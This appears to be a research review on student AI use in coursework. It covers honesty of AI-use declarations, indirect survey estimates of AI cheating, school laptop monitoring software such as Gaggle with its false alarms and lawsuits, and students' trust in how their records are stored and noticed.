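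Studies that group students by their declarations can misclassify those who hide their AI use. LSE's *AI Use in Assessment in Management Courses* found no significant difference in grades between students who declared AI use and those who declared none. If some of the second group had secretly used AI, the study was partly comparing AI users with each other.

### Direct and indirect questions

Surveys should get more honest answers about AI use than coursework forms do, because no grade is at stake. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students at seven UK universities. Of those who used AI in their studies, 67% said they would not use it on an assessment if told not to, while 5.2% admitted using it "most of the time" or "always" when they knew it was forbidden. If both figures come from the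 same question, more than a quarter gave an answer in between.

Students may still not trust a survey enough to answer truthfully. Indirect questioning protects them because no one can tell from a student's answer whether that student cheated. In *How vulnerable are UK universities to cheating with new GenAI tools?*, Newton (2025) used a form of indirect questioning called a list experiment with paid, anonymous UK undergraduates. One group saw six harmless statements, such as one about wearing glasses for reading, and reported only how many were true of them. The other group saw the same six plus a seventh saying that they had cheated on a university assessment with AI in the past year.

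If the first group averaged 2.40 true statements and the second 2.62, the extra 0.22 would come from the seventh statement, so about 22% of students would have cheated. (These averages are invented, but the result is close to Newton's.) A student who reported seven true statements would have revealed that they had cheated, so Newton combined zero and seven into one option, "0 or 7".

Newton also asked the first group directly whether they had cheated with AI. In *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, Nguyen and Goto (2024) had made the same comparison among Vietnamese undergraduates.

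| Students | Admitted cheating when asked directly | Estimate from indirect questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vietnam | 9.6% | 23.7% |
| UK, all students | 8.9% | 21.9% |
| UK, AI users only | 11.0% | 26.4% |

In both countries, direct questions found only about 40% as much cheating as indirect questions did. The UK estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval about 9% to 35%) and would be weak evidence of a gap on its own, but the similar result from Vietnam strengthens it. If students under-report this much to a stranger when they are anonymous, they will probably under-report more on a form with their name on it.

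Another indirect method is randomized response, which Reiter, Jörling and colleagues (2025), in *Student (Mis)Use of Generative AI Tools for University-Related Tasks*, used to estimate cheating with AI in exams among 498 students at a European university. In a common version of the method, each student secretly rolls a die. Those who roll a one say yes whatever the truth, those who roll a six say no, and the rest answer honestly. If a share π of students cheated, the expected share of yes answers is

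1/6 + (4/6)π.

If 30% say yes, π is 20%. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes came from a cheat or from the die.

Rismanchian and colleagues, citing Reiter and colleagues and Nguyen and Goto, write that 20% to 34% of students report cheating with AI under such methods. They caution that it's unclear whether these students cheated once or repeatedly.

The largest study, a survey of more than 95,000 students at 20 public research universities, found less cheating. It also used indirect questions. Igor Chirikov discussed the results in an interview with Kapoor, of UC Berkeley. At least 9% of AI users had cheated with it, rising to 26% of daily users. About two thirds of the students used AI, so at least 6% of everyone surveyed had cheated with it. Chirikov points out that the data are from spring 2024 and that AI use has grown since. Newton's estimate covers roughly the same academic year,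 so that growth doesn't explain the gap between the two studies. They sampled different kinds of students, and Chirikov calls his figures conservative.

Indirect questions also leave students to decide what counts as cheating. One of Newton's respondents, who is dyslexic, had AI turn research notes into a first draft and called this cheating "by technicality". Another had ChatGPT write an essay plan and said it wasn't cheating. A student who believes that an AI-written plan isn't cheating will leave it off a declaration and answer no to any survey that asks about cheating, however well the survey protects anonymity.

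A university could use indirect questions to check how complete its declarations are, but a single course has too few students. Newton's list experiment had about 1,250 students, and its margin of error was still plus or minus 13 percentage points. With 300 students, the margin would be about 26 points.

### The trust penalty

Students have some reason to worry about how a teacher will react to a declaration of AI use. *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people trust someone less after learning that the person used AI. According to Eller College of Management's *Eller Research Shows Disclosing AI Use Can Backfire*, trust fell in all 13, across more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust in graphic designers fell by 20% when they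 learned that the designers had used AI.

Schilke and Reimann found that trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed its output. It also fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory, so making a form compulsory may not protect the students who fill it in honestly. The drop was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate. It may shrink as AI use becomes more normal, though this is still unclear, according to a University of Arizona article.

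These studies are experiments, so they are good evidence that disclosure caused the loss of trust, but their results are less certain to apply to coursework. In the education example, students judged a professor, whereas a teacher reading a declaration judges a student. A teacher who has told the class to use AI may also not mind that a student used it.

Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the AI use than when the user declared it. This gives students a reason to declare AI use, but only if exposure is likely. Suppose a teacher's trust in a student falls by 16% if the student declares AI use and by 30% if somebody else exposes it (the second figure is invented). A student who cares only about trust should then stay quiet unless the chance of exposure is above 16/30, or 53%.

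### Why heavy users may declare least

The deterrence model can describe this choice more generally. Let D be what a student expects to lose by declaring AI use, including marks and trust. Let p be the believed chance that a teacher discovers undeclared use, F the penalty for hiding it and c the moral cost of hiding it. The student declares if

D < pF + c.

If p is 0.05, F is 60 and c is 4 (again, invented values), the right-hand side is 7. A student who used AI to fix some commas might put D at 2 and declare it. A student who had AI write the essay might put D at 12 and not declare it, even with the same conscience and the same fear of discovery, so the teacher would mostly receive declarations of minor use.

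Du and He (2026) interviewed Chinese students for *Enabling and Inhibitory Pathways of University Students' Willingness to Disclose AI Use*. One student was willing to declare help with grammar or with organising ideas, but less willing if AI had contributed more to the writing. Another expected that declaring AI use would make the teacher check the assignment more carefully.

Du and He also surveyed 546 students at several Chinese universities. Students who felt safe from unfair judgement were more willing to disclose their AI use. A student one standard deviation higher on feeling safe was about half a standard deviation more willing to disclose, with worry about judgement held constant (β = 0.48). Students who worried about negative judgement were less willing (β = −0.31). Those who saw their teachers as supportive and the rules as fair tended to feel safer.

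A second survey, of 324 students at one university, gave similar results. In *Examining EAP Students' AI Disclosure Intention* (2026), Du and He found that students who thought teachers were likely to detect or question their AI use were slightly more afraid of negative judgement, and students with more of this fear were less willing to disclose their use. The deterrence model instead predicts that a greater chance of discovery makes students more willing to disclose. Both effects could exist, but the survey can't show which is stronger because its statistical model had no direct path from expected detection to disclosure.

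Both surveys measured what students said they would do, not whether they filled in a form. They also measured everything at one time, so they cannot show whether feeling safe makes students more open or whether students with little to hide feel safer and see the rules as fairer.

### Clearer forms and fairer treatment

Critics think declarations cause problems that better forms would not fix. An article in Times Higher Education warns that declarations risk "punishing honesty, rewarding deception" and creating mistrust between students and teachers. Wonkhe's *Trained to stop learning* (2026) suggests that declarations "may be making things worse".

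The usual reply is that students would be more honest if the form were specific and the teacher treated their answers fairly. Micallef and Petrovska designed two such forms for a computer science department, one for writing and one for programming. On the programming form, students report separately on planning, generating code, improving code, understanding the material and writing documentation, rather than ticking a single box. For each activity, they rate any AI use as minor, moderate or extensive and give example prompts. "Extensive" means that the work would be significantly different without AI. The form presents the declaration as a description of how the student worked, not an admission of guilt.

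Such a form should help students who don't know what counts as AI use, provided the teacher also explains which tools it covers. A teacher could also learn from it that most of a class is generating code and few are asking for explanations. But it does little to reduce D for a student who broke the rules, and a longer form takes more work to complete. Students also may not give the details it requests, since the Louisiana State students who wrote "Every question" had been asked for details.

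Teachers will find it harder to promise fair treatment where AI is banned. If they penalise declared use, students will learn not to declare it, and if they don't penalise it, the ban will have little effect. Declarations are therefore likely to work better where AI is allowed and the teacher wants to know how students used it.

Nobody has tested Micallef and Petrovska's forms yet. The evidence for fair treatment is mostly correlational. Student Voice AI's *Consistent GenAI governance is associated with student trust and disclosure* summarises one study, by Xia and Wei, in which consistent AI rules were associated with more trust and disclosure. The instructor who followed up on flagged essays also got accurate acknowledgements afterwards, but there was no comparison group.

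A proper test would randomly assign students to different forms and compare their answers with another record, such as the logs of a chatbot provided for the course. Counting completed forms would not be enough, because a friendlier form might attract more declarations only from students with little to hide.

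## Investigations and surveys of school device monitoring

Monitoring software on a school laptop can record what a student typed without relying on the student to disclose it. Most American schools now use such software. Its makers sell it mainly to spot suicide risk, bullying and violence, but schools also use it to enforce rules, including rules on AI.

The evidence comes from surveys, journalism and court cases. These sources can show what happened to particular students and what people say about monitoring, but not what would have happened without monitoring.

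### From scan to alert

*'Why does my boyfriend hit me?'* (Bryan and Lurye, 2025), an investigation by The Seattle Times and the Associated Press, describes how Gaggle works. A machine-learning program scans what students write or search for on a school laptop or tablet at any hour, and on a personal device whenever they log in to a school account. If the program finds a possible sign of self-harm, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to a human reviewer at the company. If the reviewer thinks the problem may be serious, Gaggle alerts the school, by phone if the danger seems imminent. In rare cases where nobody answers, the company may ask the police to check on the student.

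About 1,500 school districts with some 6 million students use Gaggle, and more than 7,000 schools or districts used GoGuardian's products in 2021. Securly sells similar software. Axios' *Schools turn to AI to monitor students' mental health* (2018) reports that GoGuardian originally searched for keywords, which produced thousands of needless alerts, but added AI to improve accuracy. Lightspeed Alert also uses AI, along with human reviewers, and Lightspeed Systems' *Suicide Prevention* says the product monitors students' activity "across all sites".

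Schools may still see messages that students delete. Lurye (2025), in *Schools are using AI to spy on students*, reports that two students in West Palm Beach, Florida, typed something threatening about a teacher on a school computer and then deleted it. Lightspeed Alert detected it anyway, and a schoolmate said "they were taken away like five minutes later".

Conversations with chatbots can trigger alerts too. The files that Gaggle flagged in Vancouver, Washington, included excerpts from students' role-play with AI chatbots. Laird, Dwyer and Quay-de la Vallee (2025) found in *Hand in Hand* that 31% of students who talk to AI for personal reasons do so on a device, tool or software from their school. Forty-two percent of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past year. A student who confides in a chatbot on a school laptop may therefore end up talking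 to a school counsellor about it.

### Alert counts and false alarms

Reporters obtained figures for four districts that used Gaggle.

| District | Period | Published figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawrence, Kansas | 10 months | More than 1,200 alerts, almost two thirds of them non-issues |
| Vancouver, Washington | October 2023 to October 2024 | Alerts about nearly 2,200 students, roughly 10% of enrolment |
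| Owasso, Oklahoma | 2023–24 school year | Close to 1,000 alerts, including 281 for suicide and 168 for harassment |
| Polk County, Florida | Four years | Nearly 500 alerts, leading to 72 involuntary hospitalisations |

The Associated Press used public records to calculate the share of alerts that were false alarms in Lawrence, the only district with a published figure. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework. The principal's office summoned students from one photography class because Gaggle had flagged their pictures for nudity. The software had already deleted the photos from their school accounts, but some students had copies that showed Gaggle was wrong. Another student said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The district later adjusted the settings to reduce false alerts.

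If Gaggle's staff reviewed these alerts as usual, a person had already checked the false alarms and passed them on. A school might still reasonably accept two false alarms for each real one, because missing a suicidal student is far worse than having an unnecessary conversation with a healthy one. That ratio would be harder to accept if every false alarm sent a police officer to a student's home. A school would also need to know how many students in danger the software missed, which none of these figures measure.

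Alert counts are also a poor measure of how many students are in danger. Polk County has more than 100,000 students, so its figures amount to less than one alert a year for every 800 students. In Vancouver, Gaggle raised alerts on one student in ten in a single year. Vancouver's students are surely not 80 times as likely to be in danger, so the districts probably used different settings or counted different kinds of alert.

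### The case for safety monitoring

Supporters argue that distressed students often write things they would never say to an adult, and that schools have too few counsellors to notice everyone who is struggling. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, says that administrators short of money and staff have turned to monitoring software. Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, compares leaving students unmonitored to "a digital playground without fences or recess monitors".

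School staff describe cases where alerts helped. A counsellor in Vancouver said that families often don't know their child is struggling until the school contacts them. In the Highline district near Seattle, a middle-school student who may have been a victim of trafficking used Gaggle to communicate with staff, knowing that someone was reading. Officials in Lawrence say the technology detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. A second Vancouver counsellor said that even a false alarm can be useful because it gives her a reason to meet a student she doesn't know.

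These accounts are good evidence that monitoring can lead adults to students they would otherwise have missed. They can't show how many lives it saves, because nobody knows what would have happened to those students without an alert. A friend might have told a teacher, or the student might have recovered without help. Similarly, Polk County's 72 hospitalisations show that authorities acted on alerts, but not whether the students were better off. A lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told Lurye that many children remember involuntary examination as traumatic.

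Comparing suicides before and after a district buys the software wouldn't settle the question either, because suicides are too rare. Suppose a district of 20,000 students would normally expect two suicides a year. Even if the software did nothing, there would be about a 41% chance of one or none in the following year:

e⁻² × (1 + 2) ≈ 0.41.

A convincing study would need to include many districts, ideally with each starting monitoring at a randomly chosen time, and track suicide attempts or hospital visits as well as deaths.

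*Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a RAND study, draws on interviews with school staff, parents and advocates. K-12 Dive reports that the researchers thought monitoring software could be a useful part of suicide prevention, but the people they interviewed worried about privacy and the lack of research on accuracy. According to Bryan and Lurye, the RAND team found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

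It may be fairest to compare monitoring with other uses of the money. Vancouver's contract cost $328,036 for three school years, roughly the cost of one extra counsellor. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the RAND researchers, points out that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school that has too few counsellors to respond. Adults also have to act on what they learn. In Owasso, which had used Gaggle since 2016, federal investigators found that the district had shown "deliberate indifference" to some families' reports of sexual harassment.

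### Students who hold back

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil-liberties organisation, has surveyed students, teachers and parents about monitoring for several years. *Hidden Harms* (2022) reported that about half of students, and more than six in ten of those with a learning difference or physical disability, were uncomfortable expressing their true thoughts and feelings online when they knew they were being monitored.

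Those answers measure only comfort, but some students say they have changed what they search for. Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, learned about Gaggle and stopped looking up anything personal, including questions about her period, on her school laptop. "I was too scared to be curious," she told the reporters. The Vancouver counsellor said students find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

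If students hold back in what they search for or write, that could weaken the safety case for monitoring as well as students' privacy. A fall in alerts, like a fall in requests to a school chatbot, may only mean that students have moved to their phones. The Highline student shows that some students can also write more openly because they want an adult to see it. No published study has compared what students search for or write before and after monitoring begins, so the size of either effect is unknown.

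Monitoring students secretly can avoid some of this self-censorship, but it does harm when they find out. Durham Public Schools in North Carolina piloted Gaggle in 2021, and most staff surveyed found it helpful. Then a student disclosed something private in an assignment after a teacher had promised confidentiality, and Gaggle alerted school officials. According to a classmate, even the teacher hadn't known about the pilot. An advocate also told the school board that an alert about self-harm had outed a student to an unsupportive family. The board voted to stop using Gaggle in 2023 because it decided the software wasn't worth the risk of outing students or damaging their relationships with adults.

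### Discipline and police contact

Schools often use monitoring to punish students. In the 2022 survey, 78% of teachers whose schools monitored students said the software had flagged students for discipline, and 54% said it had led to a referral to a counsellor or another qualified adult. Seventy percent said one purpose of the monitoring was to find breaches of disciplinary policy. Fewer than half said one purpose was to detect mental health crises or threats to others.

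In the same survey, 44% of teachers said monitoring had led to police contacting students at their school. If officers question one student at a school with 60 teachers, all 60 could truthfully report it. The survey is therefore better evidence that police contact happens at many schools than that any one student is likely to experience it.

In August 2023, officers arrested a 13-year-old in Tennessee after Gaggle flagged an offensive joke she had made to friends in a school chat. Her mother says the context showed it wasn't a threat. According to the family's lawsuit, the authorities strip-searched her and kept her parents from speaking to her until the next day. A court then ordered eight weeks of house arrest. The software wasn't the only cause, because Tennessee had recently passed a law requiring schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Patterson said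 the school had misused Gaggle, which is meant to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police.

The Center for Democracy & Technology's latest survey covered 806 teachers, 1,018 parents and 1,030 high-school students. In 2024–25, 89% of teachers and 87% of students said their school used monitoring. Laird and colleagues found that discipline and police contact remained common but had mostly levelled off or fallen slightly since the previous year.

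### Unequal effects

Students who have only a school computer probably face the most monitoring, because they use it for their private lives as well as homework. In the latest survey, 90% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it covered school-issued devices, and 29% said it covered students' personal devices. Thirty-nine percent said it continued outside school hours. Michigan Public's *1 in 5 high schoolers has had a romantic AI relationship* (2025) reports that Elizabeth Laird, who led the survey, is especially concerned about false alarms and arrests among students who can't afford their own computer.

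Some evidence suggests that monitoring has more serious consequences at poorer schools. Education Week (2023) reported that teachers at schools with federal funding for low-income students were more likely to know of a student whom police had contacted because of monitoring. But this compares schools, not students with and without their own computer, and these schools may differ in how much contact they have with the police regardless of monitoring.

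Students who own a laptop can still be monitored. Gaggle scans school accounts on any device, and Owasso refused to let Zoe Reiland bring her own laptop to school. Laird and colleagues found that students reported most consequences more often where schools monitored personal devices, though those schools may be stricter in general, and many of them also monitored school devices.

LGBTQ+ students also report more harm from monitoring. In 2022, 29% said it had outed them or someone they knew, compared with 9% of other students. They were also more likely to report trouble with a teacher (56% versus 44%) and contact from police or another adult about a possible crime (31% versus 19%). Some of the gap may arise because LGBTQ+ students are more likely to know each other, so several may be describing the same case. The risk is still real, since screenshots in the Vancouver files potentially outed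 at least six students to school officials.

Using this software to catch cheating with AI would add another inequality. Suppose 100 students have their own computer and 100 poorer students have only a school laptop, and 20 in each group use a chatbot against the rules at home. Software on the school laptops could detect up to 20 of the poorer students and none of those using their own computers. The school would then have records of cheating only by poorer students, though the gap would shrink if those students used their phones instead.

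### The Lawrence lawsuit

Students in Lawrence have gone to court over their school district's use of Gaggle, which began in November 2023. Student journalists at Lawrence High School complained that Gaggle could expose their confidential reporting, and administrators agreed to exempt them. The students allege that the district never honoured the exemption (Schneider, 2026, *Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*).

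In August 2025, nine current and former students sued the district in federal court. They argue that Gaggle violated their rights to free expression and protection from unreasonable searches, and that it flagged and seized students' art and journalism, according to the school's student newspaper (LHS Budget, 2025). The district denies breaking the law.

The district asked the judge to dismiss the case, citing the end of its contract with Gaggle that summer. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district didn't tell the court it was now monitoring students with a similar product, ManagedMethods. When student journalists requested records about the switch, the district delayed for months. The judge ruled that the district had violated the state's open records law and had not acted in good faith, and in summer 2026 ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in the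 students' legal fees.

Those rulings concern the records, not whether the monitoring was constitutional. As of late September 2026, the main case was still going, with a jury trial due in January 2027. The school board disbanded its AI committee in October after four meetings, before the committee had recommended any specific policy, according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district’s AI committee disbanded with no specific policy recommendations* (2026).

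### When one system looks for danger and cheating

Schools can use the same software for safety monitoring, to find students who may come to harm or hurt others, and for integrity monitoring, to find broken rules on coursework. Safety monitoring should lead to someone helping the student, while integrity monitoring usually leads to an accusation. In the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Out of Step* (2024), 37% of teachers said their school used activity monitoring to detect cheating with AI, but only 24% had received training in using it this way.

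Integrity monitoring deters cheating only if students believe that staff will see what they type, but safety monitoring works best if students keep writing honestly about how they feel. A student who has asked a chatbot to write an essay has good reason to switch to a private phone, and may then confide in a chatbot there too. Many students could face this choice. In the 2025 survey, 53% said that they or a friend had used AI for homework help that the teacher hadn't allowed, and 42% reported its use for mental health support. The survey doesn't show how many had done both.

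Combining the two could also reduce students' trust in the adults who respond to alerts. If a counsellor opens a conversation flagged for self-harm and finds a request for a finished essay, reporting the request would punish the student over a conversation that was flagged to get them help. Ignoring it would be kinder, but students can't count on that unless the school has promised it. This loss of trust is plausible, but researchers haven't tested for it by comparing combined systems with separate ones.

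Parents and students support monitoring most strongly when it is meant to keep students safe. But when AI is involved, parents don't seem to distinguish sharply between keeping students safe and catching cheating. In 2024, 42% would have opted their child out of AI used for safety, and 43% out of AI used to detect cheating or plagiarism.

A school could reduce the conflict by sending safety alerts only to counsellors and promising not to use them in cheating cases. It would also have to keep the records secure. In Vancouver, the district accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 sensitive student documents, with names included, because anyone with a link could open the screenshots without a password. Gaggle now requires a login after 72 hours, but leaves the links open until then so that staff who get a late-night alert on their phones can respond quickly.

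## Surveys and consent studies on trust, notice and where records are kept

A promise to keep safety alerts out of cheating cases will reassure students only if they know about it and believe it. Most research on this kind of trust relies on students' opinions of monitoring they have experienced or only imagined. These opinions show what students object to, but are weaker evidence of what they would do.

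### What students say about being watched

Medical students at Leiden University in the Netherlands were more accepting of proctoring software than the students in Balash and colleagues' survey, most of whom thought it unnecessary to track their gaze. In *Medical Students’ Perspectives on Online Proctoring During Remote Digital Progress Test*, Meulmeester, Dubois and colleagues (2021) surveyed 597 Leiden students in September 2020, when the pandemic had moved exams into students' homes. About 45% agreed that universities should be allowed to proctor the test, 32% were neutral and 23% disagreed. Approval rose to 77% if proctoring would prevent delays to their studies.

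The two surveys may be consistent, since a student can accept proctoring in order to graduate on time and still think gaze tracking is unnecessary.

The Leiden students accepted proctoring but still worried about it. About 60% were confident that the software would not invalidate their test, but 69% were afraid that it would, even though they had not cheated. At least 29% must therefore have said both. People can fear an outcome even when they think it is unlikely. Students worried most about looking away from the webcam (62%) and about noise from family, roommates or neighbours (54%).

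Only 35% of the students invited took part. The participants had just finished an unsupervised practice test and had to imagine that someone had proctored it, though most had taken a real exam under the same software before.

In American high schools, unclear rules add to the worry. Jake Chanenson and colleagues interviewed 18 students about ChatGPT, according to the University of Chicago Department of Computer Science. The rules often changed from one classroom to the next, so an English teacher might allow brainstorming with ChatGPT while a mathematics teacher called it cheating. Some students felt watched even when they had done nothing wrong. One described a trusted teacher who flagged students she had known all year, including her favourites.

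That account fits Frey's argument that monitoring does more damage where the relationship is personal. But 18 interviews can't show how common the experience is. Most of the students lived in the Midwest, and they were describing a time before schools had settled on rules for ChatGPT.

### When students learn that software is sensing them

*AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested how students react when they find out that software is monitoring them. The researchers showed 132 Australian university students six short videos of a learning system that detected when a student was struggling. In some videos the system displayed a hint, and in others it announced that a teacher was coming to help. The first two videos didn't mention sensing. In the other four, students were told that the system was using a camera to judge either their attention from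 their gaze or their emotions from their face.

After each video, students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| The student's view of the system | Sensing not mentioned | Sensing disclosed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It could make learning easier | 3.60 | 2.56 |
| It could help me get better grades | 3.50 | 2.66 |
| Being observed would distract me | 2.97 | 3.90 |
| Learning with it would be more enjoyable | 3.07 | 2.00 |
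| I feel anxious about using it | 3.03 | 4.22 |
| I fear making mistakes | 3.01 | 3.82 |

It made no significant difference whether the camera tracked gaze or emotion. One student complained of having to "act and force myself to look more attentive". Such acting would distract the student and make the system less accurate.

The videos without sensing always came first, so some of the change could come from the order. Students may have grown tired of the videos, or judged the later systems more harshly because they could compare them with the earlier ones. But order probably doesn't explain all of the change, because ratings of whether the system would help too much barely moved (3.08 and 3.12), while the other ratings fell by a large amount.

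Students also disliked the system calling a teacher. Before they were told about the sensing, their average anxiety was 2.22 when the system gave a hint and 3.84 when it called a teacher. After they were told, the averages were 3.93 and 4.50. Students were therefore nearly as anxious about a teacher coming as about a camera. Some said they wanted to choose when to ask for help, and others feared embarrassment in front of classmates.

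These students were reacting to cameras that read faces, so the results don't apply directly to saved chats or keystroke logs. In the Provena course, where students used a recorder, only 22% felt pressure from it. The difference may be due to the kind of monitoring, or to the Provena students having got used to a real system while the others were imagining one.

### Opinions and behaviour

One student in the sensing experiment threatened to wear a mask and sunglasses to class, or to stay away. Nobody tested whether students would do so. Chanenson's interviews contain a more specific account of evasion. One student described generating an essay with ChatGPT, putting it through a paraphrasing tool, testing it with an AI checker and, if the checker flagged it, altering it with Grammarly. This student was reporting behaviour rather than predicting it, but the only evidence is the student's own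 account.

Syndergaard and Edwards (2024) gave students more control over ShowYourWork, the keystroke recorder from Hart and colleagues' study, and looked at whether they used that control. Students could delete parts of their keystroke history and check their own file for signs of plagiarism. According to Tran and colleagues, few used the delete option and students' reported comfort changed little.

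This result has several possible explanations. Most students had viewed the original recorder positively, so their comfort had little room to rise. Students may also have feared that a gap in the log would look worse than whatever they deleted. The checking tool wrongly flagged nearly every file, which could have cancelled out any reassurance. A checker that worked might have had a different effect, so the study doesn't show that control is worthless to students.

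Students' preferences also depend on the alternative. Anna Mills, a writing teacher, asked her followers on X to imagine choosing between an essay written in class and one written at home with every keystroke visible to the instructor. Mills reports in *Writing process tracking is coming to Grammarly* that the 287 replies split almost evenly. She notes that the sample was not random, and her followers were not necessarily students. But the question is more realistic than asking whether people like surveillance, because many teachers now choose between these two options.

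Inside Higher Ed describes consent bias, which arises when students who refuse to share data differ from those who agree. Suppose 30 students in a class of 100 have broken the rule on AI. If 80% of the honest students consent to share their records but only 40% of the rule-breakers do, the researchers' sample will contain 56 honest students and 12 rule-breakers. They will estimate the rate of rule-breaking at about 18%, when it is 30%.

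Many students may not realise they have any choice. In a survey by Inside Higher Ed and College Pulse, only 22% of students believed they could restrict access to the data their college collected about them.

### Who can read, copy, demand or lose the records

A record may be stored on the student's device, on a school server or with an outside company. Anyone who can read it can usually copy it, if only by taking a screenshot, so moving the original later doesn't remove any copies.

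| Where the record is | Who can normally read it | Who may demand it | How it could leak or disappear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Student's own device | The student | A teacher, as a condition of marking the work, or a court | Theft, a broken disk or deletion by the student |
| School server | Authorised staff | The student or a parent, where the law allows, or a court | Staff mistakes, hacking or poor backups |
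| Outside company | School staff, and company staff or subcontractors if the contract allows | The same people, plus authorities that send an order to the company | A breach affecting many schools, or the company closing |

Keeping the log on a device protects the student only if the student controls the device. A school that owns the laptop may be able to open the files remotely. If students have to submit the log with their work, as in ShowYourWork, the teacher gets a copy wherever it is stored. Under the deterrence model, a log that must be submitted should deter cheating about as well on the student's device as on a server, since the student expects the teacher to see it either way.

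A log that the student controls is easier to alter. Software can guard against this by calculating a hash, a short code derived from the whole file, at the end of each session and sending only the hash to the school. Changing even one keystroke in the log would change the hash, so the school could later confirm that nobody had edited the log, but couldn't read it in the meantime. The student could still have copied a chatbot's answer by hand while the log was running.

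Moving records from a company to a school doesn't necessarily make a leak less likely. Suppose 100 schools each have a 1% chance of a leak in any year. If they keep their own records, the chance that at least one of them has a leak is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

but each leak exposes one school. If they all use one company that also has a 1% chance of a leak, most years pass safely and a single failure exposes all 100. The average is one exposed school a year either way. A large company may have better security than a small school district, which would favour the company. Districts can certainly make mistakes of their own, as Vancouver did when it gave reporters access to students' unredacted files.

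Mills likes that a Grammarly Authorship report belongs to the writer, but Grammarly still holds data from the writing. By her account, the company used customers' data to train its models unless they opted out.

### Does the holder matter to students?

The experiments closest to testing this question come from outside education. *Balancing Privacy and Data Utilization*, a vignette study, described imaginary data trustees to people in Germany and the United States, varied the details and asked which ones they would accept. Data trustees are independent bodies that look after data on other people's behalf. The study reports that storage location, operator and supervision seemed to matter less than expected. Anonymity, the benefits and who would receive the data influenced people's decisions, although how much depended on the field. A significant share of people rejected trustees outright.

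These priorities may not carry over to schools. *Data sharing in learning analytics* (Longin, Briceno and Poquet, 2025) found that willingness to share learning data depended on the context and changed after group discussion. Participants raised different points about data on how they had studied than about data on their results. The paper also suggests that people may see privacy differently in education than in health.

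Still, students seem to care a great deal about who receives their data. In the sensing experiment, Han and colleagues found that students were more concerned about others, including teachers, learning about their emotional states than about a data breach. Keeping the records on a school server would not address the first concern, because teachers are among the people students don't want to see them.

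Some students are willing to let teachers and classmates see their data. *FATE in MMLA* (2024) reports that, in interviews about recordings of team simulations, 12 students thought the whole class should have access to their data, mainly so that they could reflect and learn together. One student wanted staff to see only graphs, in case they judged someone who was having a bad day. In *Lessons Learnt from a Multimodal Learning Analytics Deployment In-the-wild* (2023), all 20 students interviewed were willing to share their data for education if people outside their class could not identify them. Both groups were discussing performances that their teammates had already watched, whereas a private conversation with a chatbot may contain questions that nobody else has heard.

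### A trustee with the key

Encryption can divide control so that no single party can read a record. *Seeking Consent for Programming Process Data Collection with Trustee-Based Encryption* (Fischer, Barthelmes and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach. For example, a student's code editor could encrypt the log before sending it to the university. The university would store the encrypted log, while a trustee would hold the key but have no copy of the log. The trustee would help unlock the log if agreed conditions were met, such as the student's consent or a formal cheating case.

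Tran and colleagues, citing Fischer's paper, suggest telling students that instructors will review a recording only when they have specific cause for suspicion. Encrypting the recordings and giving a trustee the key could make that promise more credible. Students would no longer have to trust the instructor to keep the promise, but they would have to trust the trustee to refuse improper requests and not lose the key.

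It is less clear that better protection would lead more students to consent. Wang, De Viti and colleagues (2024), writing about medical data in *The Role of Privacy Guarantees in Voluntary Donation of Private Data*, note that privacy technology can ease people's concerns, but that its effect on willingness to donate remained unclear. Students' consent to a recorder is also weak evidence of how the recorder affects cheating. A trustee who rarely unlocked records might make students more comfortable but also convince them that nobody checks.

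Schools could also run an AI model on their own computers, or on students' laptops, so that conversations never reach an outside company. The company's staff could not read the chats, and a security breach there would not expose them. Teachers could still read the chats if the school kept them, so a student embarrassed to ask a basic question might hold back just as much. The school would also have to maintain the system, and a model small enough to run on a laptop may be a worse tutor.

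No study appears to have varied who held students' AI records and then measured cheating or learning. The trial of teacher access to chats suggested earlier could be adapted to do this. Researchers would store each group's chats in a different place, give teachers the same access to all of them, and tell students so. Any difference in behavior between the groups would then probably be due to the storage arrangement. If teacher access also varied, researchers couldn't tell which change caused the difference.

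### What a useful notice contains

EDUCAUSE's *Student Data Privacy and Security*, based on a 2022 survey of 820 American undergraduates, links confusing data policies to students' lack of trust in their institutions. The survey can't prove that confusion causes the distrust, but students can hardly make an informed choice about a policy they don't understand.

"We use software to support academic integrity" tells students almost nothing. A more useful notice for a programming course might read:

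"The editor saves what you type and paste in homework files. It does not record your screen or webcam. Your instructor can replay the file but will do so only if something looks unusual. They will talk to you before taking any action. Mistakes and rewrites are normal. An outside company stores the logs, and we delete them eight weeks after final grades."

The notice should also name the company and give a contact for reporting mistakes. If the instructor plans to replay every file, the notice has to state that instead. Research on notices about learning data suggests that more detail about what is collected improves understanding, but that the choice between text and a diagram may matter little.

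Han and colleagues found that students worried more about not knowing how their data would be used than about not understanding how the algorithm works. Explaining machine learning to students would therefore be a poor substitute for telling them who reads the transcripts. *Lessons Learnt* similarly warns that too much technical detail in advance may not make things clearer, and recommends explaining complex systems in person so that students can ask questions.

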